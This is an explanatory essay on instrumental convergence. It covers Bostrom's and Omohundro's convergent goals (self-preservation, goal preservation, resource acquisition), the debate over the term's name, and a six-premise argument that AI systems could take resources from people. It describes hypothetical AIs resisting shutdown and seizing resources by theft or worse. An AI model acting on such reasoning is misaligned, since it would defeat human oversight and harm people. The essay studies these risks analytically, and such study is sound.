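# Instrumental convergence: what it claims, why its name misleads, and the argument that AI and people would compete for resources

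## What does "instrumental convergence" claim?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different ultimate aims would want many of the same means, such as money, energy, computing power and their own continued existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim in 2012, building on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The claim covers any agent that plans, including people, but most of the literature is about artificial intelligence, because researchers can use the claim to guess how a machine might behave without knowing exactly what its goal is. It is also a premise in a well-known argument that a very capable AI could do people great harm without any ill will toward them.

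### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. Agents with very different final goals can share an instrumental one. For example, a woman saving to sail round the world and a neighbour saving to endow a donkey sanctuary would both accept a pay rise, even if neither values money for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes this point with plane tickets. Passengers generally buy them because they want to get somewhere, and they don't have to enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, an AI system could gather resources without any built-in desire for them.

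Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, described an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His description applied whether the designers used neural networks or theorem provers. "Wanting" here refers to how a system selects its actions, and the argument does not depend on whether the system feels anything.

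Real situations involve trade-offs and uncertainty, and for these Omohundro borrowed the economists' notion of a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Write U(o) for the utility of an outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability that action a leads to it. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

with the sum running over all outcomes, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent's utility is simply the number of paperclips it makes, the stock example in this field. One plan yields 100 paperclips for certain. Another yields 300 with probability one half and otherwise none. The second has an expected utility of 150, so the agent takes the gamble. If the second plan also ruins somebody's business, the totals stay the same, because the function counts paperclips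 and nothing else.

Omohundro expected AI systems to fit this description because agents that don't fit it lose out. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for each leg and ending up no better off by their own standards. Omohundro thought a self-improving system would find and remove such flaws in itself. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more cautious about a related case, inconsistent beliefs about probabilities. A clever bookmaker can exploit those beliefs, but an agent that never expects to meet one loses little by keeping them and saves some effort. The utility function is probably best treated as an idealisation that real systems may approach to very different degrees.

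### From Minsky's theorem prover to Bostrom's thesis

AI researchers usually credit the oldest version of the worry to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. In it, someone sets a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. The available computers are too slow, so the machine turns the Earth into more of them. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a version in which the machine turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing humanity in the process, and attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

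In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) turned the anecdote into a general argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His running example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games against good players. The robot can't win games once somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that the robot would have reason to break into computers and rob banks, since nothing in its utility function counts against either.

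"Goal-directed" has to mean a good deal more here than "built to do a task". Readers who know actual chess programs tend to doubt Omohundro's example, because an ordinary program assigns its numbers to board positions, and no sequence of legal moves would get it money. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a research group at Utrecht University, took Omohundro to be describing AIs of the kind that already existed, and argued that the alarm was misguided. That seems right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot has a utility function that covers games won in the world, and it can model what happens to those games if it acquires a second computer or loses its power supply. According to Arbital, a system will not treat more computing power as useful unless it represents itself as a program that achieves more when it runs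 on more hardware, or unless training has rewarded it for behaving as if it did.

Bostrom's 2012 paper supplied the definition that most later writers start from. Certain instrumental goals are convergent, he wrote, in that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and this holds across a wide range of final goals and of situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a step from "useful" to "sought" that critics have since attacked. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the definition almost word for word. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Most people file a tax return, and for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. (His own word, "convergence", has attracted complaints too.)

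Bostrom listed five such goals:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can still work on its goal next year.
- Goal preservation: if somebody changes the agent's final goal, its future self will stop working towards the present one.
- Cognitive enhancement: an agent that reasons better, and knows more, makes better choices about how to reach its goal.
- Better technology: more efficient tools turn the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
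- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time are the inputs to almost any project, so having more of them allows more of the project.

He noted exceptions to most of these. An agent might adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Knowledge takes time to acquire, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own. An agent may also stop needing some of its cognitive ability, as the young sea squirt does when it attaches itself permanently to a rock and digests part of its brain.

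"Wide range" is vague, and Arbital tries to define it more precisely. Its definition covers every utility function that fits into a short computer program, between 20 and 1,000 bits long, and that a real agent could compute and act on. A type of action, such as gathering more matter and energy, counts as convergent if the best course of action an agent could find is of that type for at least 90 per cent of these functions. Arbital acknowledges that the threshold is arbitrary, and nobody has run the count, so the entry relies on a considered guess about the result. The definition still shows that the claim concerns a large majority of possible goals and allows for exceptions. For example, someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for timber, even if doing so would serve most other goals.

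### The orthogonality thesis

Convergence alone is no cause for alarm. Arbital points out that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) devoted to human happiness would also want matter and energy, because it could use them to build a slightly larger and happier civilisation. Convergence is worrying only if the agent is highly capable and gives human beings no weight. One might hope that such an agent is impossible, because anything clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough to see that human lives matter.

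Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two orthogonal axes without moving along the other. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who will always choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well for the life he prefers. Similarly, Bostrom argues, even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a system might plan brilliantly and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He concedes that a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals,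 and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that is indifferent to people, and the convergence thesis implies that it would have reasons to act on the world they live in. Someone who rejects orthogonality can accept every item on Bostrom's list and still expect a superintelligence not to harm anyone.

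Orthogonality, however, is a thesis only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it leaves open how easy it would be to give a system a particular goal, though he thought a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be technically easier to build in than human values. That is less obvious now that developers train large models on human text. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, raises two doubts before setting them aside to examine convergence itself. First, much technology performs tasks without having desires, except in a loose sense, so perhaps clever technology could too. Second, if developers train a system for some task, it seems likelier to desire to perform that task than to have a desire drawn at random from all possible ones. The second doubt is harder to answer, since "almost any final goal" includes many goals that training might never produce.

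### The agent that calculates pi

Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, which sounds harmless. Pi has no last digit, so the agent never finishes, and whatever plan it has, it could calculate further with more processors, memory or energy. According to Arbital, an agent has a use for every joule it can get if, for every plan, there is a better one that uses one more joule. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, basic matter and energy could serve almost any goal, which for this agent means turning them into computers. It could use the rest for backup systems and defences to keep the calculation going.

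Giving an agent a limited goal may not limit its behaviour as much as one would expect. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, an expected-utility maximiser could still raise the probability that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification by checking repeatedly with better instruments. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, it has no reason to stop. Arbital describes an agent that would stop, but someone would have to deliberately design it so that its goals are achievable with limited effort in a limited region and its utility function penalises large effects on the world.

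People might switch the pi agent off or change its goal, and either would mean fewer digits. Their bodies and surroundings also contain matter and energy that could be used for computers. Bostrom writes in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The agent's utility function has no term for people, so the agent is not hostile to them, but harming them does not in itself lower its utility.

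This need not make the agent dangerous at first. While it depends on people for electricity and repairs, it may produce the most digits by cooperating with them, and it would then behave well. Bostrom worries that if the agent came to expect more digits from a world without people, it would stop cooperating and act on that expectation, even though its final goal had not changed. He limits the most extreme version of the claim, that such an agent would seek resources without end, to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to gather and convert resources, or that faces competitors of similar power.

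### Resource acquisition and the other four

The items on Bostrom's list differ in how they bring an agent into conflict with people. An agent can often improve its cognition or technology without leaving anyone worse off. If the chess robot finds a faster search algorithm, everyone else still has the algorithms they had before. Omohundro treats efficiency and resource acquisition as separate drives, and the only drawback he counts for an efficiency improvement is the one-time effort of discovering it and putting it in place.

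Self-preservation and goal preservation bring an agent into conflict only with people who try to shut it down or change its goals. That conflict is over control, so it could happen even in a world with unlimited energy.

Acquiring resources can bring an agent into conflict with people who have never interfered with it and may not know that it exists. Energy, land and raw materials are rival resources, meaning that one party cannot use them while another is using them. Other instrumental goals add to an agent's need for resources, since faster thinking usually takes more hardware and strong defences take materials. Omohundro adds that speed matters, because whoever reaches a resource first can keep others from using it. If somebody else already holds the resource, he expects an agent to have reasons to obtain it "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

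## Why is the name misleading, and what has been proposed instead?

Someone new to the phrase "instrumental convergence" would probably not guess that it concerns AI systems taking things from people. The word "convergence" causes most of the confusion. To mathematicians and machine-learning engineers, it means that a process settles towards a limit, but Bostrom's thesis describes no such process. In everyday English, people whose views converge are coming to agree, but two agents can need the same barrel of oil without agreeing on anything. The term is also so broad that two people can both use it correctly for quite different behaviour. Researchers have suggested several replacements, but none has displaced the original name so far.

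### "Drives" and "unintended instrumental actions"

The term "instrumental convergence" replaced Omohundro's word "drives". Bostrom granted that "drives" was short and evocative, but rejected it because it suggests an urge. Omohundro's definition involves no urge, but in his 2013 post he likened the drives of AI systems to those of humans and animals, reasoning that a system will act on them unless something contradicts them. He explained that he chose the word "drives" because the same subgoals appear in such a wide variety of systems.

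Having a drive to protect something differs from protecting it as a means to a goal, and the difference shows when protecting it no longer serves the goal. Arbital imagines a spectator who watches a chess program guard its pawns and concludes that it has a drive to protect them. The program then sacrifices a pawn because doing so makes checkmate more likely. It had been choosing the best move all along, and that move usually kept the pawns. Similarly, an AI that maximises paperclips would have no reason to tear down a working paperclip factory for its metal.

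Talk of instincts has muddled public debate as well. In September 2019, AI researchers including Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio argued online about an article titled "Don't Fear the Terminator". According to its subheading, AI never had to evolve, so it didn't develop a survival instinct. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* (2021), Alex Turner replied that even if evolution produces survival instincts, other things might too. Omohundro's chess robot has no instincts but still has a reason to stay plugged in. Turner thought the debate was too confused to introduce anyone to the subject, though he blamed the lack of formal definitions more than the vocabulary.

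"Drive" may still be the right word for some systems. Arbital gives the example of human curiosity. A purely calculating agent would seek information only when it expected it to be useful, but natural selection gave people a desire to learn even when they have no use for what they learn. Training might similarly lead an AI system to pursue resources for their own sake, in which case "instrumental" would be the misleading word in the name.

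Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), rejected the terms "drives" and "instrumental goals" in favour of "unintended instrumental actions". He argued that an agent that maximises utility has no goals except those in its utility function, so the things Omohundro and Bostrom listed are simply actions. Such an agent will spy on people, lie to them or manipulate them only if doing so increases its utility. Hibbard thought it especially important not to treat these actions as separate motives that conflict with the utility function. He had already used the word "unintended" in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which proposed an agent design meant to avoid some kinds of unplanned behaviour.

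Hibbard's choice of words fits his view of the remedy. He thought these actions were too numerous and subtle for anyone to list them all and defend against each one. If people prefer a history in which AI agents do not spy, lie or manipulate, some utility function expresses that preference, and he wanted designers to look for it. People may be unable to find that function or get a system to adopt it, but his advice to work on the goal before the actions it leads to is reasonable.

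Hibbard's phrase has two weaknesses as a name for the thesis. Many unintended actions, including ordinary bugs, have nothing to do with convergence. The phrase also depends on what the designer intended, which makes no difference to the person who loses out. If a thief builds an AI to empty bank accounts, the thefts are intended, but the victims are in the same position as if a chess robot had robbed them to pay for tutoring.

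### Turner's "robust instrumentality"

Turner is best known in this field for proving theorems about when agents seek power. In December 2020 he published a rewritten version of an earlier post on that work, changing "convergently instrumental" in the title to "robustly instrumental". He calls an action robustly instrumental if it helps to achieve many different objectives. He argued that "robust instrumentality" suited Bostrom's thesis better because Bostrom's definition doesn't mention limits or converging processes. It describes means that are useful for a wide range of goals, which would help even if no agent ever learned anything or changed its behaviour.

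Turner's complaint seems fair. Arbital compares an agent that makes diamonds with one that makes paperclips. Their products might have nothing in common, since diamonds don't need to contain iron, but both agents would want an efficient way to move energy around. The two plans start out alike and end up different, so "divergence" would describe them at least as well. *Instrumental convergence thesis*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, defines the thesis as a "hypothesised overlap in instrumental goals" and then describes agents converging towards those goals. A draft by Gallow states the thesis without the word "convergence", as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means.

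Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the original term was flawed but did not think Turner's was any better. They discussed it in the comments under a post in which Ngo had introduced a "training convergence thesis", the claim that a wide range of training environments would lead an advanced AI to develop goal-directed behaviour aimed at certain convergent goals. Turner disliked the label because many things may converge during training, and an outsider would not know which of them it referred to. Worse, "convergence" might suggest that the incentives persist however long the training goes on, which could be false.

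Ngo replied that "robust" is as misleading as "convergence". If someone calls life on Earth very robust, people take it to mean that life would be hard to wipe out, and very few would think it means that life was likely to arise in the first place. Turner meant something closer to the second reading, that certain means are useful for many different goals. Ngo also thought most people would take "instrumentality" to mean a general habit of reasoning from ends to means, whereas Bostrom made the stronger claim that specific goals, such as acquiring resources, would usually emerge.

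Ngo and Turner also had different tests in mind. Ngo expected most machine-learning researchers to associate "robust" with changing an agent's inputs or current state and checking whether its behaviour persists. Turner meant keeping the environment fixed, varying the reward function (the rule that scores outcomes for the agent), and checking how often a given action is the best one. His term works for that purpose, but readers would have to know the purpose before they could understand the term, and the same is true of "convergence".

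In the exchange, Ngo also offered "training goal convergence thesis". Turner liked this much better than the original because "goal" could refer to a final goal or an instrumental one, and Ngo had pointed out that a trained system might pursue resources as either. Ngo suggested "ubiquitous instrumentality" for the wider thesis, though he conceded that it wasn't a pretty phrase. Turner had considered "attractive instrumentality", after mathematical attractors (states that a system tends to fall into), but he knew that most people would think of good looks. He also wondered whether the field needed separate names for claims about optimal behaviour and claims about what training produces.

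Part of the disagreement was over how hard it would be to switch names. Turner guessed that if researchers agreed on the new name, it would spread through the AI alignment community within a year or two. He cited "optimization daemons", an early name for optimising systems that might arise inside a trained model, which researchers had replaced with "mesa-optimizers" without much difficulty. Ngo thought this was a poor comparison because only a small group had ever used "optimization daemons", while Bostrom had a very large readership, and changing one of his central terms would confuse many people for quite a while.

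The proposed term "robust instrumentality" did not catch on, and Turner went back to the old vocabulary. He still prefers "convergently instrumental" to "instrumentally convergent", because the usefulness converges, not the agent. Changing the word order probably helps as much as adopting the new term would have, with far less effort.

Neither phrase resolves what may be a more serious ambiguity, which is that one name can cover both a claim about usefulness and a prediction about behaviour. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out to clarify a usage in which calling power convergent means that many agents would find it conducive to their goals "and hence" would pursue it. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, follows Gallow in distinguishing a "Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis". Adding "Value" is clumsy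 but useful, because something can be valuable to an agent that never pursues it.

### Cars and strawberries

Other complaints concern how much the term covers. In *Instrumental Convergence Bounty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Logan Zoellner (2023) offered $100 for the first example of instrumental convergence that was surprising, reproducible and natural, meaning that nobody had built it to demonstrate instrumental convergence. He wanted the example to test his definition of corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction.

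In the strategy game *Civilization IV*, a player gathers food and gold and may go on to take over the world. Zoellner didn't count this as an example of instrumental convergence, because taking over the world was the intended way to win. One commenter objected that a theory should explain the most ordinary examples first. Any program that learns to collect gold because gold helps it win would be an example, and there must be dozens of these already.

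Zoellner meant something narrower. In his example, somebody asks an AI to duplicate a strawberry, and it takes over the world to maximise research into strawberry duplication. A commenter replied that even a well-behaved AI would need equipment, experiments and a good deal of general knowledge about biotechnology, so the proper solution would also involve a lot of instrumental convergence. Zoellner accepted this and objected only to the excess. He thought an aligned AI should stay within a budget of resources or decline the task.

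At this point another commenter argued that the discussion needed a new word. Resource acquisition is a standard example of instrumental convergence, so someone who asks for examples and then rejects a program that acquires resources must be asking for something else. The commenter compared this to asking for examples of cars when you want a red 2005 Toyota Camry, and said that if people want to talk about that particular Camry often enough, they should give it a name. Somebody suggested "resource domination" or "instrumental resource acquisition".

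The two suggested names mean different things. An AI built to duplicate strawberries that buys a microscope is engaged in instrumental resource acquisition, and nobody has reason to object. "Domination" implies that others lose access to something or lose the power to object, which is much closer to what Zoellner was looking for. It may be too strong, though, since an AI could leave people short of electricity simply by outbidding them, without dominating anyone.

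The entry that won the $100 was about obstruction more than resources. About eight years earlier, a user called Hastings had modified the chess engine Stockfish to reward moving its king up the board. When the engine searched only a few moves ahead, it marched the king forward at once. When it searched deeper, it mostly attacked the other player first, apparently to make the board safe, and moved the king late in the game. This annoyed Hastings, who wanted sample games that made a joke opening look good. The example is only suggestive evidence, because the engine still assigned infinite value to checkmate and may have attacked partly for that reason. Another user proposed removing the value of checkmate, and Hastings agreed that this was the right next step.

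### Two people who want the same loaf

The word "convergence" normally suggests grounds for cooperation, as in "a convergence of interests". In the argument about AI, it refers to wanting the same means, which can be grounds for conflict. For example, two customers who both want the last loaf in a bakery are opponents because they want the same thing. If one of them wanted something else, they would have nothing to quarrel about.

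The complaint that the name is misleading seems to have no established advocate. Jamie Freestone, in *There is only one goal*, comes close. He calls "instrumental convergence" a bad name in passing, without explaining why, then warns that a highly competent AI that competes with humans for resources would almost certainly destroy some of them. His stated objection is to the word "goal". He believes that keeping oneself going comes before every other aim, because anything that fails to do so disappears. He cites the glowing bacteria inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which camouflage the squid in return for sugar, and argues that the glow exists only because it helped the bacteria survive. On this view, survival is the final goal that the others serve, which reverses Bostrom's account. That seems right about squid, whose ancestors went through a very long process of selection, but a program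 can also persist without seeking to survive, because people find it useful and maintain it.

AIs that want the same means for different ends are rivals, whereas AIs with the same final goal may give way to one another. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, if two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the more capable one can control the universe. This makes sense if both want there to be as many paperclips as possible and neither cares who makes them. A paperclip maker and a diamond maker could both use the same power station, but neither has such a reason to give way to the other.

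Whether shared wants lead to conflict depends on several things that the name leaves out. One is scarcity. Let *a* be the energy an AI wants, *h* the energy people want and *s* the supply. The two sides cannot both be satisfied if

a + h > s.

If two agents each want 80 units of a resource, both can have them when there are 200 units but not when there are only 100. "Convergence" describes both cases equally well. Comparing demand with supply also matters only for rival resources, where one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is rival, but a recipe isn't, because two people can both copy it.

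How the parties feel about each other also matters. A father and his hungry daughter may want the same loaf, and he will probably give her most of it because he wants her to eat. An agent that is indifferent to people lacks that reason to share, though it may have others. If the two customers are about equally strong, each may prefer half a loaf to a fight, but if one could take the whole loaf at no risk, the other would have to rely on that person's goodwill or on the baker. Convergence alone is not enough to cause resource competition, in which AI systems and people want the same rival resources and there is not enough for both. The outcome of such competition would depend on whether the parties are indifferent to each other and how strong each one is.

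Competition can also cause convergence. In *Toy model: convergent instrumental goals* (2016), Stuart Armstrong describes a simple world in which agents can kill or remotely alter one another. He concludes that the richer and more competitive the environment, the more it pushes agents towards the same instrumental behaviour, even when that behaviour temporarily goes against what they want. For example, an agent surrounded by rivals might need defences whatever its goal, though it would have little use for them if it were alone on a planet. So some of the overlap in what agents seek may result from the conflict it is supposed to explain.

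### The case for keeping the name

Even so, a name with "competition" in it would not fit self-preservation or goal preservation, because any conflict they cause is over control. Philosophers also debate these goals separately. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, goal preservation comes off the list of convergent goals, and the case for resource acquisition has to be judged on other grounds.

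The term also has a precedent in biology. In convergent evolution, unrelated lineages develop similar traits because they face similar problems. The marsupial moles of Australia and the golden moles of Africa are not closely related, yet both have short digging limbs and useless eyes. This is much like agents with different goals arriving at similar methods. Similarity alone does not produce rivalry, however, since moles on different continents do not compete for food.

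The objection that "convergence" implies a process approaching a limit is also weaker than it first appears. The word doesn't always describe a process, since roads converge on a town without moving. Arbital also describes one way in which agents do approach a limit, which is that their methods should become more alike as they get better at choosing means. For example, two very strong chess engines are more likely to find the same solution to a problem than two weak ones. This claim about increasing skill is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, though his definition doesn't include it.

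The name "instrumental convergence" also leaves open whether AI systems and people would come into conflict. "Resource domination" would imply that they would, and a reader who accepted only that agents have means in common might feel committed to that conclusion too. "Power-seeking", the most common alternative in recent work, has some of the same drawback because it already describes what an agent does.

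The old name is also well established. LessWrong's topic page, which carries Arbital's entry, lists more than a hundred posts, including one by Turner from January 2026 that again has "instrumental convergence" in its title. Newcomers meet the phrase in primers such as AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?* (2025), which also applies it to people, who want different things but often converge on similar means. Ngo was probably right that the drawbacks of a general switch would outweigh the benefits. Writers who mean competition over resources can call it that, and keep "instrumental convergence" for the overlap in means.

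| Name | Who used or suggested it | What it brings out | What it leaves out or obscures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI drives | Omohundro | The behaviour is the default and takes effort to prevent | The agent needs no urge, only a reason |
| Instrumental convergence | Bostrom | Different final goals have means in common | Scarcity, rivalry, indifference and relative strength |
| Unintended instrumental actions | Hibbard | The utility function is the only source of motivation | Many different goals lead to the same actions |
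| Robust instrumentality | Turner | Usefulness survives a change of goal | Which means are useful, and what "robust" refers to |
| Convergently instrumental | Turner | It is the usefulness that converges | The same things as "instrumental convergence" |
| Ubiquitous instrumentality | Ngo | The pattern is widespread | Which particular goals would emerge |
| Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis | Gallow | Being useful differs from being sought | Who else wants the same means |
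| Instrumental resource acquisition | A commenter on the thread by Zoellner | The means in question are resources | Whether anybody goes short |
| Resource domination | The same commenter | Others may lose access or control | Self-preservation, goal preservation and harmless acquisition |
| Resource competition | A plain description | Both sides want things that they cannot both have | Why agents with different goals would want the same things |

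## How does the argument get from useful resources to competition with people?

Wanting the same means does not by itself bring AI systems and people into conflict. Written out, the argument that they would compete has six premises:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals.
2. More resources help with nearly all goals, and such systems will seek them.
3. The resources are rival, and the supply is limited.
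4. People need or want the same resources.
5. The systems' goals give too little weight to people's use of those resources.
6. Taking the resources costs the systems less than trading for them or doing without.

If all six premises are true, some AI systems will take resources that people need or want. Premise 2 is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to resources, and someone could accept it while rejecting any of the later ones.

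Published versions of the argument often do not separate the steps. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) goes from the observation that a power-seeking AI will want property that people hold to the prediction that a superintelligence will "simply take" whatever it finds useful. The prediction follows if the superintelligence does not care what people lose and would itself lose little by taking things. A reader might well accept one of these conditions and doubt the other.

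*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a better-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which also has six premises. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He then argues that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this will scale up until humanity has lost all its power, and that the loss would be an existential catastrophe. The argument about resources has a much weaker conclusion, which would be true even if an AI only diverted a town's electricity for a week.

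Each step needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about routes to catastrophe in general, and adds that blocking one route leaves others open, such as deliberate misuse. The conclusion can also be doubtful even if every step is plausible. If each of the six premises has a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is only about 26 per cent.

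### What the argument loses without each premise

The argument needs premise 1 because an AI system without goals might use a great deal of electricity, as an aluminium smelter does, but would not seek more. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that any agent with goals needs resources. An AI agent needs computing power to run, much as people need food. The paper draws the fairly hopeful conclusion that whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over what it does.

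*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that stories about convergence usually feature an optimiser with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals. People have no single utility function, and the paper argues that a truly intelligent AI would have to be similarly flexible. This may be right, but having many goals does not reduce an agent's need for resources. A person with ten hobbies usually has more uses for money than a person with one. The objection seems stronger against premise 5, because an agent with many goals may have some that favour people. Relatedly, the paper traces language models' values mostly to the people who wrote the texts they learn from.

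Premise 2 combines two claims that Thorstad separates. "Goal realization" is the claim that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal pursuit" is the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to seek those means. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. If only goal realization is true, AI systems could find people's resources useful without ever trying to take them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the corresponding claim about power, though he thinks it may be of limited use for prediction.

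Rejecting premise 2 would not show that misaligned AI is safe. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2021, without relying on instrumental convergence, that misalignment could be catastrophic.

Premise 3 moves from an agent wanting more resources to it wanting resources that others would otherwise have. *How to Count AIs* includes legal rights among an agent's resources, and only some of these rights are rival, such as the title to a field. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a system that maximises its chance of success. Letting people use some of the resources for other purposes would lower that chance, so the system has a reason not to let them. It would have no such reason if resources weren't scarce, and some writers think the universe holds enough for everyone.

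Even a scarce resource causes no conflict if only one side has a use for it. If an AI wanted only the waste rock around old mines, people would probably be happy to let it have the rock. Premise 4 excludes such cases, and it is hard to deny for energy, land and computing power. People may also depend on things they would never think to say they want. For example, few people think about the sunlight that falls on a wheat field, but the wheat in their bread needs it to grow.

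Premises 5 and 6 are easier to understand together. Let *g* be what an agent gains, by its own standards, from having some resource, and let *L* be what people lose if the agent takes it. Let *w* be the weight the agent gives to that loss, *k* the cost of taking the resource, and *t* the most it could get by trading or doing without. The agent will take the resource if

g − wL − k > t.

Suppose g is 10, L is 100, k is 2 and t is 5. The agent then takes the resource only if w is below 0.03, so even slight concern for people would protect them. If g were 1,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, the agent would take the resource at any weight below 9.93. How much weight is "too little" therefore depends on how much the agent stands to gain and on what its alternatives are.

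Thorstad names both kinds of failure. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent counts the disempowerment of people as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", the agent may count disempowerment as very bad, but it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm. He contrasts these with an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, which is misaligned, strictly speaking, but gives nobody reason to fear it. Premise 5 therefore requires that developers make large mistakes in a particular direction, not just that they make mistakes.

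Agents have already made small mistakes in that direction. Thorstad cites one that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it cut down the forest. He replies that such agents were very simple, and that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make errors of this kind. He asked GPT-4o, which he considered far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it can recognise the mistake, but weaker evidence about how a far more capable agent would act if the tumours really would speed up its work.

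If premise 5 is false, the other premises do not show that AI would harm people. *Misalignment or misuse?* gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to protect people from harm. Such an AI would not wipe people out for their energy.

Premise 6 concerns whether the agent could succeed in taking other people's resources. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) points out that the paperclip maximiser story rests on an unstated assumption that it could. The paper drops that assumption and requires the AI to spend resources to gain power. Reaching power level *s* takes *c(s)* resources, and each further step takes at least as much as the one before. An AI with power *s* can take everything held by agents with less power. It must therefore take from the weak first to get the resources it needs to gain power over the strong. If it lacks the resources for the early steps, it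 can't reach the later ones, even if it wants to.

Even an agent with the upper hand might prefer to leave people alive, but this also depends on how many resources it would take. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) compares this to the choice between executing a criminal and jailing him, where execution takes fewer resources. An AI would need some concern for people to choose the option that takes more, and according to the paper, instilling that concern would already be a considerable success.

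When Omohundro listed the drives he expected in AI systems, he also proposed two remedies. One is to give the systems cooperative goals, which would make premise 5 false. The other, which would make premise 6 false, is to set up laws and enforcement like those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. He recommended both, which seems wise because a law that deters an AI of roughly human ability may not deter a much stronger one.

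### A model with regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tries to put part of this argument into mathematical form. The paper says that its theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious. The formal version is useful because it makes the argument's assumptions explicit.

In the model, the universe consists of *n* regions, and at any time each region *i* is in some state *sᵢ*. A single agent chooses an action for every region at every time step. It divides a pool of resources among the regions, and it can't use the same resource in two regions at once. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may change the region's state, use up resources, or produce new ones that the agent can allocate to any region at the next step.

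"Resource" has a broad meaning here that includes technologies, because owning one lets the agent turn some resources into others. The model can also include space travel by making all actions in a distant region ineffective until the agent has acquired and spent the resources needed to get there.

The agent's utility is a sum over the regions,

U(s) = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ),

and it chooses the feasible strategy that leads to the final state with the highest total. Only the final state counts, so the agent gives no weight to anything that happens to a region along the way. (When Thorstad restates the model, he adds up utility over all the time steps instead.) An agent is indifferent to region *i* if *Uᵢ* has the same value whatever state the region is in. It may still act there, but only to obtain resources for use elsewhere.

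Dividing the universe in this way makes it possible to examine the hope that an AI with no interest in people would ignore them and pursue its goal elsewhere. People are placed in one of the regions, and the question is when a maximising agent would leave that region's resources untouched. The model already assumes much of the argument, namely that the agent has a goal, that it can't use a resource twice, and that the people in their region do nothing to stop it.

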